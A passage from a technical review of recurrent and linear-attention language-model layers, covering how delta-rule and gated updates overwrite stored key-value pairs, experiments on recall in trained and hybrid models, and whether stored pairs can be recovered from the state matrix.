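Most of the gain at 1.4 billion parameters remains when the state starts at zero, so the gain does not come mainly from knowledge stored during training. But in the last three rows, where only the number of columns changes, making the state sixteen times larger added only 1.3 points, even though in theory it should have made room for more than ten times as many associations. Many RULER tasks require remembering only a few items, and for those the sparse keys and the untouched columns may matter more than the size of the state.

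Extra room should help most on tasks where the text is full of similar keys and the model may have to look up any of them. The eight-billion-parameter model still failed on these tasks, scoring 4.7% and 1.2% on the two hardest, compared with 58.0% and 29.8% for full attention. In a separate experiment, Cabannes and colleagues held the state size fixed and made the keys as distinct as possible, and the share of exactly correct answers rose about tenfold. When they held the keys fixed instead, larger states did better. The pair-store view predicts both results. Crowding doesn't make the overlap between keys inevitable, since two keys that each picked 64 columns at random from 230,400 would share a column less than 2% of the time.

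## What happens when a stored value is overwritten

Capacity tests usually give each key a single value. In text, however, values often change, as when a character moves house or a program reassigns a variable, and a later passage may depend on the current value. In theory, the delta rule can retrieve that value if both writes use the same key, but the additive rule cannot.

### Keys that return with new values

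Schlag and colleagues tested this with sequences of 40 key-value pairs, drawn at random with replacement from 20 keys and 20 values. Each sequence ended with a query for one of its keys, and the correct answer was the value most recently paired with that key. On average, such a sequence contains about 17 of the 20 keys, 12 of them more than once. A feature map gave the keys enough dimensions for all 20 to be orthogonal, so limited capacity could not explain a failure.

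"Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers" tests four update rules on a task where keys are assigned new values. It compares the additive rule, the delta rule, and two versions of an earlier rule from the same authors, which also replaces old values. The additive rule failed, and the delta rule had the lowest error of the four. The delta rule also had the lowest error in every larger version of the task, up to 200 keys.

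The additive rule was bound to fail because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The more informative result is that gradient descent found keys and write strengths that make replacement work. The layer computed each key from both the key symbol and the value symbol, but each query from the key symbol alone, so training had to keep changes in the value from altering the address. The earlier rule also removes old values, but without the delta rule's scaling of the keys it did worse even with the same feature map, so removing old values is not enough on its own.

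### Removing, installing and disturbing

An overwrite can remove the old value, install the new one, and change what the state returns for other keys. When a delta-rule write presents v_new under a key k of length one that used to return v_old, it removes the old value and installs the new one in the same proportion, β. For another key k_j, the read changes by an amount of size

damage = β |kᵀk_j| ‖v_new − v_old‖

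The damage is proportional to both the write strength and the overlap, and it is zero for orthogonal keys.

In the two-key example, the keys overlap by 0.6. Give the values three entries, so that old and new content stay distinguishable. The first key receives (1, 0, 0), the second receives (0, 1, 0), and a third token then writes (0, 0, 1) under the second key:

| Rule | Moment | Read with second key | Read with first key |
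|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | before the change | (0.6, 1, 0) | (1, 0.6, 0) |
| Additive | after | (0.6, 1, 1) | (1, 0.6, 0.6) |
| Delta | before the change | (0, 1, 0) | (0.64, 0.6, 0) |
| Delta, β = 0.5 | after | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.64, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Delta, β = 1 | after | (0, 0, 1) | (0.64, 0, 0.6) |

Under the additive rule, a read at the second key returns the old and new values with equal weight. The delta rule with β = 1 returns only the new value. It also changes the read at the first key by 0.85, as the formula predicts, but that read is hardly worse than before, because interference from the new value has replaced interference from the old one and the component for the first key's own value is still 0.64. Under the additive rule, both the old and new values interfere with the read at the first key.

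If every write uses exactly the same key k and nothing decays, repeated overwrites change the read at another key k_j by a total of the overlap between the two keys times the difference between the last and first reads at k. A variable that changes a hundred times therefore shifts other reads no more than one that changes once to the same final value. The effects of overwrites under many different keys do accumulate. For random keys with 128 entries, the typical overlap is about 0.09, so one complete overwrite between unrelated values shifts another read by about an eighth of a value's length.

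An additive model with a decay gate can also favour the latest value, but more crudely. Schlag and colleagues analyse a gated rule that multiplies the whole state by 1 − β and then adds β v kᵀ. At the rewritten key, this rule returns the same mixture of old and new values as the delta rule. But it also multiplies the value stored under an orthogonal key by 1 − β, while the delta rule leaves that value unchanged.

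### Separate gates for erasing and writing

Gated DeltaNet-2 has an erase gate b and a separate write gate w, so it can erase and write in different proportions. To measure how much the correction contributes, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a control with the same number of parameters and state size. The control adds each gated value without first reading what the state returns, and it applies b to the query instead. Another variant keeps the correction but averages the erase gate over its channels, which leaves one erase strength per head.

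All of these models have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The last column gives scores from *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gated DeltaNet-2 at the same size and on the same amount of text from the same collection.

| Task and text length in tokens | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Single erase strength | No correction | Gated DeltaNet-2, trained by Oh and colleagues |
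|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number in prose, 4,000 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 85.4 | 74.2 |
| Find a long identifier in prose, 2,000 | 89.8 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 80.0 |
| Find the value of one key among several, 4,000 | 37.8 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 23.8 |

The full model beats the control by 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 points. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that gating alone cannot explain the gains in retrieval. That seems right, but the correction alone can't explain them either, because the model that reads before writing does no better than the control on the last two tasks when it has a single erase strength.

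The same design scored 10 to 19 points lower when another group trained it, as the first and last columns show. On two of the three tasks, that gap is larger than the effect attributed to the correction, which is a reason for caution.

The tasks behind these scores don't require overwriting. Each key has one value throughout, and the hard part is preserving it while thousands of other tokens write to the state. The comparison is therefore evidence that correction limits damage, but it doesn't show whether the model replaces outdated values. The same applies to a comparison in a 31.6-billion-parameter hybrid, where Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 1.4 points higher than Kimi Delta Attention on an average of knowledge, code, mathematics and common-sense tests.

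### How strongly to erase

*Muir* includes a simulation of one head that measures stored associations directly. The head has a 64 by 64 state, random keys, and a fixed decay rate for each key channel. The simulation writes every new value at full strength and varies the erase strength from 0 to 2 between runs. At each step, it reads the state with an earlier key, on average from 27 steps back, and computes the squared distance between the result and the value originally written with that key.

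The error was lowest at an erase strength of 0.60, so a head that always erased completely would recall its past less well. Keys in this stream do not recur, so there are no outdated values to remove, and erasing helps only by reducing interference. Beyond 0.60, the damage to older values evidently outweighs that benefit.

Part of that erasing compensates for a read that doesn't correct for how much content each channel holds. Channels that decay slowly accumulate more content. In the simulation, the average squared size of a channel's content varied by a factor of 52, so the fullest channels dominated every read. Rescaling the query's channels to correct for this reduced the error and lowered the best erase strength to 0.50. The best scaling depends on the age of the memory, so a fixed scaling can't suit both recent and older values. The best weights favoured fast-decaying channels for values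 written two steps earlier and slow-decaying channels for values written 80 steps earlier.

A second test in the same paper does require overwriting. The researchers trained a layer with two 32 by 32 states on sequences of 256 events. About 70% of the events gave a new value to one of 96 keys, and the rest asked for a key's latest value. Some keys were far more common than others, and the most common one would receive about 35 values per sequence.

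Layers recalled older writes better when the erase gate could vary along only a few directions than when it was unrestricted, at every size the researchers tried. Restricting the write gate to eight directions or fewer made recall worse. With both gates restricted to four directions, adding a query scaling that varies from token to token raised recall of older writes by 4.2 points. The experiment measures whether the layer returns the current value, but not how much of the old value remains in the state. It also compares gated delta-rule layers only with each other, so it cannot show what the delta rule adds.

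*Muir* reports that, in full language models, a fixed query scaling keeps passkey retrieval near 100% in texts of up to a million tokens, whereas Gated DeltaNet-2 fails beyond 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. This is again a task score, and the passkey never changes, so the test does not show what happens when a new value replaces a stored one.

### When erasing adds content

Gated DeltaNet-2 uses b ⊙ k, the erase gate times the key, to read the content it will erase, but subtracts that content along k. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show in *KDA+* that this mismatch can make the state grow. For example, suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8) and the erase gate is (1, 0), so the head reads with (0.6, 0). If one row of the state is (0.8, −0.6), it is at right angles to the key and returns 0 for it, so there is nothing to remove. But reading the row with (0.6, 0) gives 0.48, and subtracting 0.48 times the key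 leaves (0.51, −0.98). The row's length has grown from 1 to 1.11, and it now returns −0.48 for the key.

With a single erase strength, the row would not have changed. Growth of 11% is harmless by itself, and decay may cancel it, but it compounds if later tokens keep amplifying the directions that earlier tokens enlarged.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 1.6 billion parameters on sequences of 64,000 tokens. Three of eight pretraining runs with Gated DeltaNet-2 broke down numerically, as did four of eight post-training runs. They then replayed the text on which one run had failed, keeping the first 64 writes and setting all later writes to zero. After that, the states of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention shrank, but the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing.

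In the full replay, the state's effective rank also fell to nearly 1 before the numbers overflowed. In such a state, almost every query returns the same vector, apart from its sign and length, so the head can hardly retrieve distinct values. The training loss showed little sign of the problem, and one run finished normally even though an entry in its state had reached 3 × 10³⁶.

Their repair, KDA+, reads and subtracts along the same vector, √b ⊙ k, and adds a supplementary write for channels where the erase gate is small. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, it scored 11.6, compared with 4.8 for Gated DeltaNet-2. Kimi Delta Attention, which never had the mismatch, scored 10.0, so most of the gain only recovers performance lost to it. In hybrid models, KDA+ scored 8.8 at that length, below the 10.5 of another repair that keeps the original update and restrains its erase gate. The study measures the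 size and effective rank of states as well as task scores, but it does not track individual associations as the states grow.

### Keeping older content in a second state

Oh and colleagues start with a case where no update rule can keep every answer. It uses three two-dimensional keys of length one. The first key is the sum of the other two, so its read is the sum of their reads. The first key's stored value stands for "no", and the other two stored values stand for "yes". If the other two reads both favour "yes", the first key's read wrongly favours "yes" too. The additive rule gets two of the three answers wrong, and even the best choice of decay gates and write strengths gets one wrong.

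Integral DeltaNet therefore adds a slow state X, which is a running average of the fast state S. With one averaging rate λ for all channels,

X_t = (1 − λ) X_{t−1} + λ S_t

A gate computed from the token decides how much each state contributes to each read. With the settings in Oh and colleagues' example, the fast state scores 1.25 for "yes" and 0.19 for "no" at the first key. The slow state scores 0.21 for "yes" and 0.26 for "no", so the correct answer, "no", scores slightly higher. The fast state still gives the correct answer for the other two keys, so the model has to learn which state suits each query.

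The early answer in this example is lost through overlap between different keys, since no key recurs. If a text does reassign a key, the slow state holds a mix of the old and new values until its average shifts to the new one. Keeping the old value could help with a question about where someone used to live, but it prevents a clean replacement.

At 1.3 billion parameters, adding the slow state improved results overall but lowered some scores. With Kimi Delta Attention, the score for finding a number in 4,000 tokens of prose rose from 70.0% to 99.6%, but the score for long identifiers at 2,000 tokens fell from 68.8% to 58.6%. With Gated DeltaNet-2, the score for one key among several at 2,000 tokens rose from 32.8% to 67.2%, but the score for a number in prose at 4,000 tokens fell from 74.2% to 65.2%. The slow state doubles the number of state entries, so some of the improvement may come from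 the extra capacity. These scores do not show whether the slow state returns the specific values that the fast state has lost.

In *Dual DeltaNet*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a value-side correction intended to reduce redundant storage and interference. After an ordinary Kimi Delta Attention update, the layer multiplies the transposed state by a selected part of the current value to find the addresses where similar content is stored. It then shifts that content towards the current key, with a strength γ computed from the token.

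This creates damage that the formula based on key overlap doesn't account for. Suppose two people live in the same city, their keys are orthogonal, and both writes store the same value of length one. If the correction uses the whole value, the second write multiplies the first person's copy by 1 − γ, even though the keys don't overlap. Training can keep γ small where different keys should share a value. Qian and colleagues report better overall results than Kimi Delta Attention, Gated DeltaNet-2 and Mamba-3 at sizes up to one billion parameters, most clearly on needle-in-a-haystack tests, so the method may well be worthwhile despite this damage.

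### Overwriting in trained language models

The best behavioural evidence that trained models replace stored values comes from the small Gated DeltaNets that handled reassigned variables perfectly far beyond their training length. But these models were trained only on such assignments. Olmo Hybrid also did well on replaced values after ordinary pretraining, though its attention layers could have looked up the latest assignment.

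Schlag and colleagues provide less direct evidence from language modelling. They trained 90-million-parameter models on Wikipedia articles and carried the state from each segment to the next instead of resetting it. Perplexity rose above 260 with additive writes but was 29.4 with the delta rule, slightly better than the delta rule's best result with resets, 31.1. An additive state evidently becomes unusable if nothing is ever removed from it. However, removal need not mean replacing the value stored under a recurring key, since a decay gate might also have kept the state usable.

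Keys may not recur closely. When a program contains `x = 4` and later `x = 7`, the short convolution mixes "x" and "=" into the key at "7", but "7" contributes too. Keys in deeper layers also vary with the context, so the later write may go to an address that only resembles the earlier one.

How close is close enough? Suppose a state contains only the old value, stored under one key, and a delta-rule write with β = 1 stores the new value under a key that overlaps with the first by c. If the two values are orthogonal and equally long, a query equal to the original key returns

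(1 − c²) v_old + c v_new

The new value outweighs the old one only if c exceeds about 0.62. With β = 0.5, a single write can never make the new value outweigh the old one at the old key, and the two have equal weight at best, when the keys are identical. If the query instead equals the later key, the new value outweighs the old one under the additive rule too, provided the keys differ. A model can therefore return current values without removing old ones if it writes each new value under a slightly different key and learns queries that match the latest key.

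Writes in Park and colleagues' model have a small effect on average, which suggests that complete overwrites are uncommon there, but the model could still make a few strong writes at the tokens where a value changes. None of these experiments recorded the old key, the new key, the write strength and the later query at such a token in a language model trained on ordinary text. It is therefore unclear whether keys in such models recur closely enough for the delta rule to replace values, or whether the rule helps mainly by limiting interference between different keys.

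## Whether trained language models retrieve from the state

A single layer trained only on recall can retrieve thousands of associations from its state. But language models train on ordinary text, where few tokens require recall, so they may never learn to use this capacity. The clearest evidence on whether they do comes from models without softmax attention.

### Rare words that appear twice

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five language models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. One used softmax attention, and the others used DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, gated linear attention and Kimi Delta Attention in otherwise matching layers. They then looked for tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text, such as "Rice" when "Tim Rice" comes up again. Only 1.7% of tokens did so. Arora and colleagues had counted 6.4%, partly because their text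 and tokenizer were different.

The comparison uses each model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, measured in nats. A difference of 0.7 nats corresponds to a factor of two in probability. On ordinary tokens, the linear models were within 0.04 nats of softmax attention. On the repeated rare pairs, they were 0.12 to 0.22 nats worse, and the gap grew to 0.33 to 0.56 nats when the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back.

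To find out what triggers recall, Lindqvist and Orvieto also compared the first and second mentions of rare single tokens:

| Rare token | Loss, softmax attention | Loss, four linear models |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | 5.79 | 5.73 to 5.85 |
| Second mention, at least 512 tokens later, after a different token | 5.36 | 5.37 to 5.55 |
| Second mention, at least 512 tokens later, after the same token | 2.41 | 2.93 to 3.26 |

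The short convolutions in these 20-layer models can together carry information across only about 60 tokens, so any benefit the linear models get from a mention 512 tokens back must come through their states. Their loss on a token drops from about 5.8 at its first mention to about 3 when it returns after the same preceding token. Some of this drop may not come from retrieval, since the preceding token can make the next one predictable even in a text where the pair is new.

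The gap to softmax attention is also largest in this last case, at 0.52 to 0.85 nats, which means that softmax attention gives the right token about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability as the linear models do. After a different token, the gap is at most 0.20 nats. The linear models therefore fall furthest behind softmax attention when the text supplies an exact cue, which is the situation an associative memory should handle best.

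### Prompts that repeat the words before the answer

Ordinary question answering can hide this weakness. On a set of TriviaQA questions with supporting documents, a softmax attention model answered 44.0% correctly and a Kimi Delta Attention model 42.7%. But the latter could answer 15.1% of the questions without the documents, from what it had learned in training.

To rule out such knowledge, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced every occurrence of the answer in each document with a random substitute. In a text about the film *Labyrinth*, for example, "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". They compared two prompts. The original prompt restated the question as a sentence to complete. The prefix prompt was the four words before the answer in the document, here "Goblin King (played by". The table shows how often each model produced the substitute.

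| Task | Typical text length in tokens | Softmax, original prompt | Softmax, prefix prompt | Kimi Delta Attention, original prompt | Kimi Delta Attention, prefix prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 309 | 7.0% | 54.1% | 6.6% | 38.8% |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 16.4% | 73.8% | 14.4% | 60.3% |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 37.0% | 59.0% | 11.2% | 25.3% |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 9.0% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 12.1% |
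| FDA | 2,271 | 52.0% | 71.2% | 5.7% | 6.7% |

Nothing in the trained weights links the Goblin King to "Syrup Check", so the Kimi Delta Attention model must have retrieved most of these substitutes from its states. A purely recurrent language model can therefore retrieve content from its states after ordinary training, at least in short documents. The pair-store view also predicts the effect of the prompt, because repeating the four words should produce a query close to the stored key. But repeating the words helps softmax attention just as much, so the need for a close match is not specific to recurrent states.

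With prefix prompts, Kimi Delta Attention retrieved 72% and 82% as many substitutes as softmax attention in the two sets of short texts, but only 9% as many in the set with the longest texts. The tasks differ in more than length, since SWDE, for example, involves extracting attributes from web pages and FDA from regulatory documents. Even so, the decline is consistent with the losses on rare words, where the gap also widened with distance.

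### Copying a passage

Copying is a more demanding test because the model must reproduce every token. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the pretrained DeltaNet and softmax models the same passage twice in a row. At each position in the second copy, the model predicted the next token given all the correct earlier ones. Even without the first copy, DeltaNet correctly predicted about half of the tokens from the preceding words in the passage alone.

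With a source of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention predicted 95.4% of the copy correctly and DeltaNet 56%, only slightly more than without a source. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet gained almost nothing from having read the passage. (Softmax attention fell to 33%, because source and copy together exceeded the length it had trained on.)

The researchers then fine-tuned DeltaNet on copying, and its accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%. The state was no larger, so its size could not have caused the original failure. Training had changed what the model wrote to its states, how it read from them, or both. But fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on text without an earlier copy, from 49.4% to 22.4%.

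### Training that rewards recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the last 20% of training to improve recall with less damage. They copied sentences to later places in the same text, so that repeated text made up about 10% of the tokens. They also gave up to five times as much weight to the loss on tokens that depend on distant context. A token counted as dependent on distant context if the model gave it more than about 2.7 times as much probability when predicting from the full text as when predicting from a window of at most 512 tokens.

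On rare pairs at least 512 tokens apart, both changes together gave all four linear models losses 0.03 to 0.15 nats lower than that of the softmax model with standard training. The architecture, state size and number of training tokens stayed the same, but average perplexity on two language-modelling tests rose by 2.0.

However, the new training also improved softmax attention by 0.37 nats on the same tokens. The linear models still trailed a softmax model trained the same way by 0.22 to 0.34 nats, down from 0.33 to 0.56. The new training therefore closed roughly a third of the gap between the architectures. The rest may reflect a limit of the recurrent layers or slower learning. When Lindqvist and Orvieto applied both changes to Kimi Delta Attention throughout training, its average accuracy on SWDE and FDA rose to 48.9%, compared with 39.1% when they applied them only at the end and 21.0%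 with standard training.

A low score on complete answers can also understate how much the model retrieves from its states. When the Kimi Delta Attention model trained this way throughout had to find a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of prose, it produced the complete number only 40% of the time. Given the correct earlier tokens of the answer, it predicted 95% of the tokens correctly. The same model produced 97% of the numbers in full at 8,000 tokens, so distance alone can't explain the failure at 4,000.

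### Which parts of the layer make recall possible

The short convolution, the delta rule and the decay gate usually come together, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with a model's recall. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, switched them on and off separately in tiny models with one layer, about 29,000 parameters and 1,024 state entries. Each sequence listed up to 32 key-value pairs and then asked for some of the values, which came from a set of 26. The table gives average accuracy with 32 pairs:

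| Recurrence | Without short convolution | With short convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| RWKV-7 without its removal term | 39.0% | 95.8% |

The convolution, which links each value to the token before it, made the largest difference, although it adds nothing to the state. Part of that difference came from the choice of learning rate. At its best learning rate, Gated DeltaNet without the convolution reached 87.0%, only 13 points lower than with it. Mamba-2 without the convolution stayed below 20% at every learning rate tested. The Mamba-2 row also understates how well that design can perform, since the official code reached 86.7% with the same state size.

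RWKV-7's removal term serves the same purpose as the delta rule's correction. It added 26 points without the convolution and 3.4 points with it. The gain was smaller with the convolution partly because there were few errors left to remove. The removal term eliminated about four fifths of the errors when the convolution was present and fewer than half when it was absent.

Another possible reason is that there is not much interference to remove once the convolution has linked each value to the preceding key. In theory, with random keys, retrieval from a plain sum of 32 key-value pairs in a matrix of 1,024 entries should return the right one of 26 values well over 90% of the time. Without the convolution, the removal term may also help link keys to values, because a delta-rule write changes the effective keys of earlier content, making the key of one token's value depend on the next token. Boesch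 and Wee did not test this explanation.

Decay made no measurable difference. In the first three training runs, DeltaNet scored 32 points lower with decay, but over 20 runs it averaged 56.1% without decay and 51.8% with it, a difference well within chance variation. These results apply only to very small states. When the models were four times as wide, every design solved every setting.

### Four pairs among distractors

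In another experiment, Boesch and Wee listed only four pairs, followed by distractors in the same format and then a query. The models had two layers, and the sequences were 64 to 256 tokens long. Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 had all handled far more pairs without distractors, but here they scored between 1.4% and 2.3% in every run, close to the 1.9% expected from guessing. Softmax attention scored 100%.

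Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to the training signal. The model has to learn to store the four pairs and protect them from the distractors, but it gets feedback on only one token at the end of each sequence. Limited capacity doesn't seem to be the cause, since four pairs is a light load. Decay is also unlikely, because accuracy was at chance even in the shortest sequences and did not depend on length.

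They therefore kept the architecture and varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, so that some examples had almost no distractors. Accuracy at the full distance rose from 0.021 to 1.000 in the best runs, and 7 of 10 runs exceeded 80%. With a fixed distance and four questions per sequence, only 1 of 10 did. The successful models read sequences in both directions, which a normal language model can't do. A left-to-right version succeeded in 5 of 10 runs with varied distances and four questions per sequence.

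Longer sequences required more careful training. At 512 tokens, training failed in all six runs that increased the distance on a fixed schedule and succeeded in all six that increased it only while accuracy held up. A model can evidently fail completely at retrieval even when its architecture can learn it.

These are toy models with artificial vocabularies, so their success rates are weak evidence about full-sized models. Boesch and Wee report a similar effect of the training schedule in models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which they had converted from attention to recurrence. But even the successful models performed at chance on tokens left out of the recall training. They had apparently learned to bind only particular symbols, whereas a general memory should work with any key.

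### Deciding what to store

When a question comes after the text it concerns, a recurrent model has to select what to store before it processes the question. Putting the question first should make recall much easier, because the model then needs to keep only one item. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this with two pretrained Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt named a person and then gave a phone book, and the model had to return that person's number.

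Accuracy in recalling phone numbers still fell as the phone book grew. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books, although the question had already identified that entry. Mamba-2 uses a single number per head and token, Δ, to control both the write and the decay. A larger Δ writes the current token more strongly and erases more of the old state. Increasing Δ at just the ten digits of the right phone number raised accuracy to nearly 100%, and reducing it there brought accuracy close to zero.

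The states could therefore hold the number until the end, and the rest of the model could read it, if the write was strong enough. But the gates did not yet reflect which entry mattered. In a linear-attention or Mamba-2 layer, the gates depend only on the layer's input, so a lower layer must first combine the question with the current entry. Yarden and colleagues found that this took nearly ten layers, and that the gates reflected the result only several layers later. By then the text had already passed through many of the layers where stronger writes would have helped. Decoders trained on the states also recovered the target less well when the word "target" was missing.

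Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, found similar problems in other recurrent models. They gave each model short fictional biographies, then asked for one detail about one person. With 16 biographies, pretrained DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, gated linear attention and RetNet models of about 1.3 billion parameters recalled only 5% to 10% of the details. Giving the person's name in advance barely helped.

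Naming the person improved RWKV-7's recall, apparently because the model matched words rather than followed the instruction. In a 13.3-billion-parameter model, an instruction to remember the person raised recall by 46 points, and an instruction to ignore the same person still raised it by 35 points.

Fine-tuning raised RWKV-7's recall without an advance cue from 13% to 84% at 64 biographies, with no change in state size. Gated DeltaNet stayed at 12% to 17% without a cue, but reached 84% to 93% in lists of up to 256 biographies when given the exact name first. Park and Yang did not measure whether fine-tuning changed what the models wrote to the state or how they read from it, so the gain can't be attributed to either.

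### What a hybrid can do without its cache

Hybrid models have another place to look things up. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let a hybrid read a context, then discarded either the KV cache or the recurrent state before it read the question. The question itself passed through all the layers as usual. For Qwen3.5-4B, the scores were:

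| Task | Both kept | Recurrent state only | KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the value of a key in a small dictionary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Return an item from a short list by position | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Answer in the language requested earlier | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Keep up a persona described earlier | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

All nine hybrids tested, including Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid, scored between 0 and 2% on retrieval when they had only the recurrent state. A bug could also have produced scores this low, because many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when they process several tokens at once. The researchers therefore checked that restoring the state changed the model's output. The success with languages also confirms that the state reached the model.

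The recurrent state still held some information about individual words. In one test, the context listed words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and the question asked whether the list included "sleep", a related word that was absent. With the recurrent state alone, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 98% of listed words, 87% of related absent words and 10% of unrelated absent words. With the KV cache alone, it accepted no absent words but only 71% of listed ones.

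Afendulev and colleagues infer from the false acceptances that the state preserves the general meaning of the words but not their identities. An associative memory with overlapping keys would also accept related words that were not listed, so these mistakes do not distinguish a store of pairs from a summary of the topic. Suppose that each of nine listed words stores the same "was listed" value under its own key of length one, and that the keys of related words overlap by 0.3. A query for a related word that was not listed then returns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 times that value, compared with 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4 times for a listed word and zero for an unrelated word. Any threshold low enough to accept listed words reliably would also accept many related ones.

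### Combining the cache and state of different texts

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that discarding half of a model's memory could itself cause some of the failures, because this never occurred in training. As a control, they prepared two contexts with different dictionary values and different language instructions, combined the KV cache from one with the recurrent state from the other, and asked a question.

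In all 600 trials that combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, Qwen3.5-4B gave the value from the cache's context in the language of the state's context. The other models mostly did the same, although Falcon-H1-34B matched both the value and the language in only about 72% of trials. Both the cache and the state came from complete contexts, so missing memory alone can't explain this split.

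The control shows which source determines the answer when the two disagree. It doesn't show that the other source contains no information, and the researchers don't claim that it does. For example, models with only the KV cache could often name the requested language when asked, even though they kept answering in English.

The researchers always kept or discarded the matrix together with the short convolution's buffer, which holds features of the last three tokens. After one of their example contexts, "Answer only in French," the buffer would still contain "French" when the question begins, so the matrix may not be solely responsible for the model's choice of language. Swapping the buffer and the matrix separately would settle this.

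### How the state directs an attention lookup

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent states play a part in exact retrieval in hybrid models. They listed eight pairs such as "mango=wood" in each prompt, asked for the value of one key, and supplied the start of the answer so that the value had to come next. In Qwen3.5-9B, the first softmax layer that performs the lookup follows a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers.

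The researchers took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They ran the model on each prompt through the second-to-last token, then copied the recurrent states of those three layers from the first prompt to the second. When the model processed the second prompt's last token, it answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the states of earlier blocks had no effect. The three layers' states must therefore have encoded which key was requested.

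When Zeng and colleagues removed the recurrent block's contribution from the softmax layer's query, attention picked the right entry only about half the time. It still picked the right entry every time when they removed the contribution from the dictionary keys instead. The recurrent block therefore helps form the query that softmax attention uses to find the value in the cache.

Removing the block left accuracy at 100% in this version of the task, although the softmax layer's attention to the right entry dropped from 0.83 to 0.06. Later softmax layers made up for the loss. The block can therefore redirect the model's answer even though the model can answer correctly without it. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less of this redundancy, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13%. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block could redirect the answer, but copying the outputs of several blocks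 together redirected it in 98% of cases.

These results are consistent with the loss of retrieval in a hybrid without its cache. Zeng and colleagues copied states after the model had read the question, while Afendulev and colleagues removed memory before the model read it. With either the KV cache or the recurrent state alone, the recurrent layers can still process the question and form the same query, but without the cache the softmax layers have no dictionary to search. When the cache and state come from different contexts, the query from the shared question selects an entry from the dictionary in the cache.

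Holding the requested key requires storing much less information than holding the dictionary. In the prompts of Zeng and colleagues, the key appears in the question and again just before the final token. The state may retrieve the key by association or just carry a summary of what the current sentence is about. Copying the state changes the answer in either case, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

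### Why hybrids do not settle the question

A hybrid's softmax layers can find exact values in their cache during training, so training puts little pressure on its recurrent states to supply them. A purely recurrent model can only get them from its states. Deleting a hybrid's cache does not turn it into a purely recurrent model, because the softmax layers remain with nothing from the context to read, and later layers still depend on their output.

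Purely recurrent models retrieve more than these zeros suggest. In *M²RNN* (2026), a Gated DeltaNet with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token, averaged 42.2% on the six reading tasks that Lindqvist and Orvieto used. It scored 32.4% on FDA, where Lindqvist and Orvieto's 340-million-parameter softmax and Kimi Delta Attention models got nothing right without the document. A transformer in the *M²RNN* comparison still did substantially better than the Gated DeltaNet.

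In a purely recurrent model, the states may hold both the key to look up and its value. Park and Yang trained a four-layer RWKV-7 on artificial lists of key-value pairs that began by naming the key to remember. With 1,024 pairs, it recalled 95% of the named items but only 7.5% of the others. They then copied the first layer's state, taken just after the named key, into a run that had not received the name. This restored recall, while copying the states of the other three layers did not. The first layer's state thus held the named key, which the later layers used to decide which value to store.

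## Whether stored pairs can be read out of the matrix

A researcher who has only a saved matrix must infer the stored pairs from its entries. If the researcher also recorded keys while the model ran, multiplying the matrix by a key should return something close to the matching value. Another method is to train a probe, a small model that learns to predict a stored item from the state. One of these methods can work on a state when the others fail.

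### The matrix alone

Suppose that a head with two-dimensional keys and values has the identity matrix as its state. The outer products of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with themselves add up to this matrix, and so do those of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6):

```
1  0     0  0     1  0
0  0  +  0  1  =  0  1

0.36  0.48      0.64  −0.48     1  0
0.48  0.64  +  −0.48   0.36  =  0  1
```

Any two perpendicular keys of length one, each storing itself as the value, produce the same identity matrix. The number of pairs can also differ, since three keys of length one at angles of 120 degrees, each storing two thirds of itself as the value, produce the identity too. All these lists give the same read for every query, so no test on the matrix can tell them apart.

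If a state holds several pairs with linearly independent keys, the matrix doesn't determine which pairs were stored. Any equally large set of linearly independent vectors in the span of those keys could have been the keys instead, with different values. If the state holds only one pair and its key has length one, the matrix determines both vectors, except that both signs could be flipped.

The matrix limits which writes could have produced it. Nazari and Rusch show that in designs such as DeltaNet, the rows of the state are weighted sums of the keys, and the columns are weighted sums of the values. A state with three independent rows must therefore come from at least three writes.

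### Which axes the model singles out

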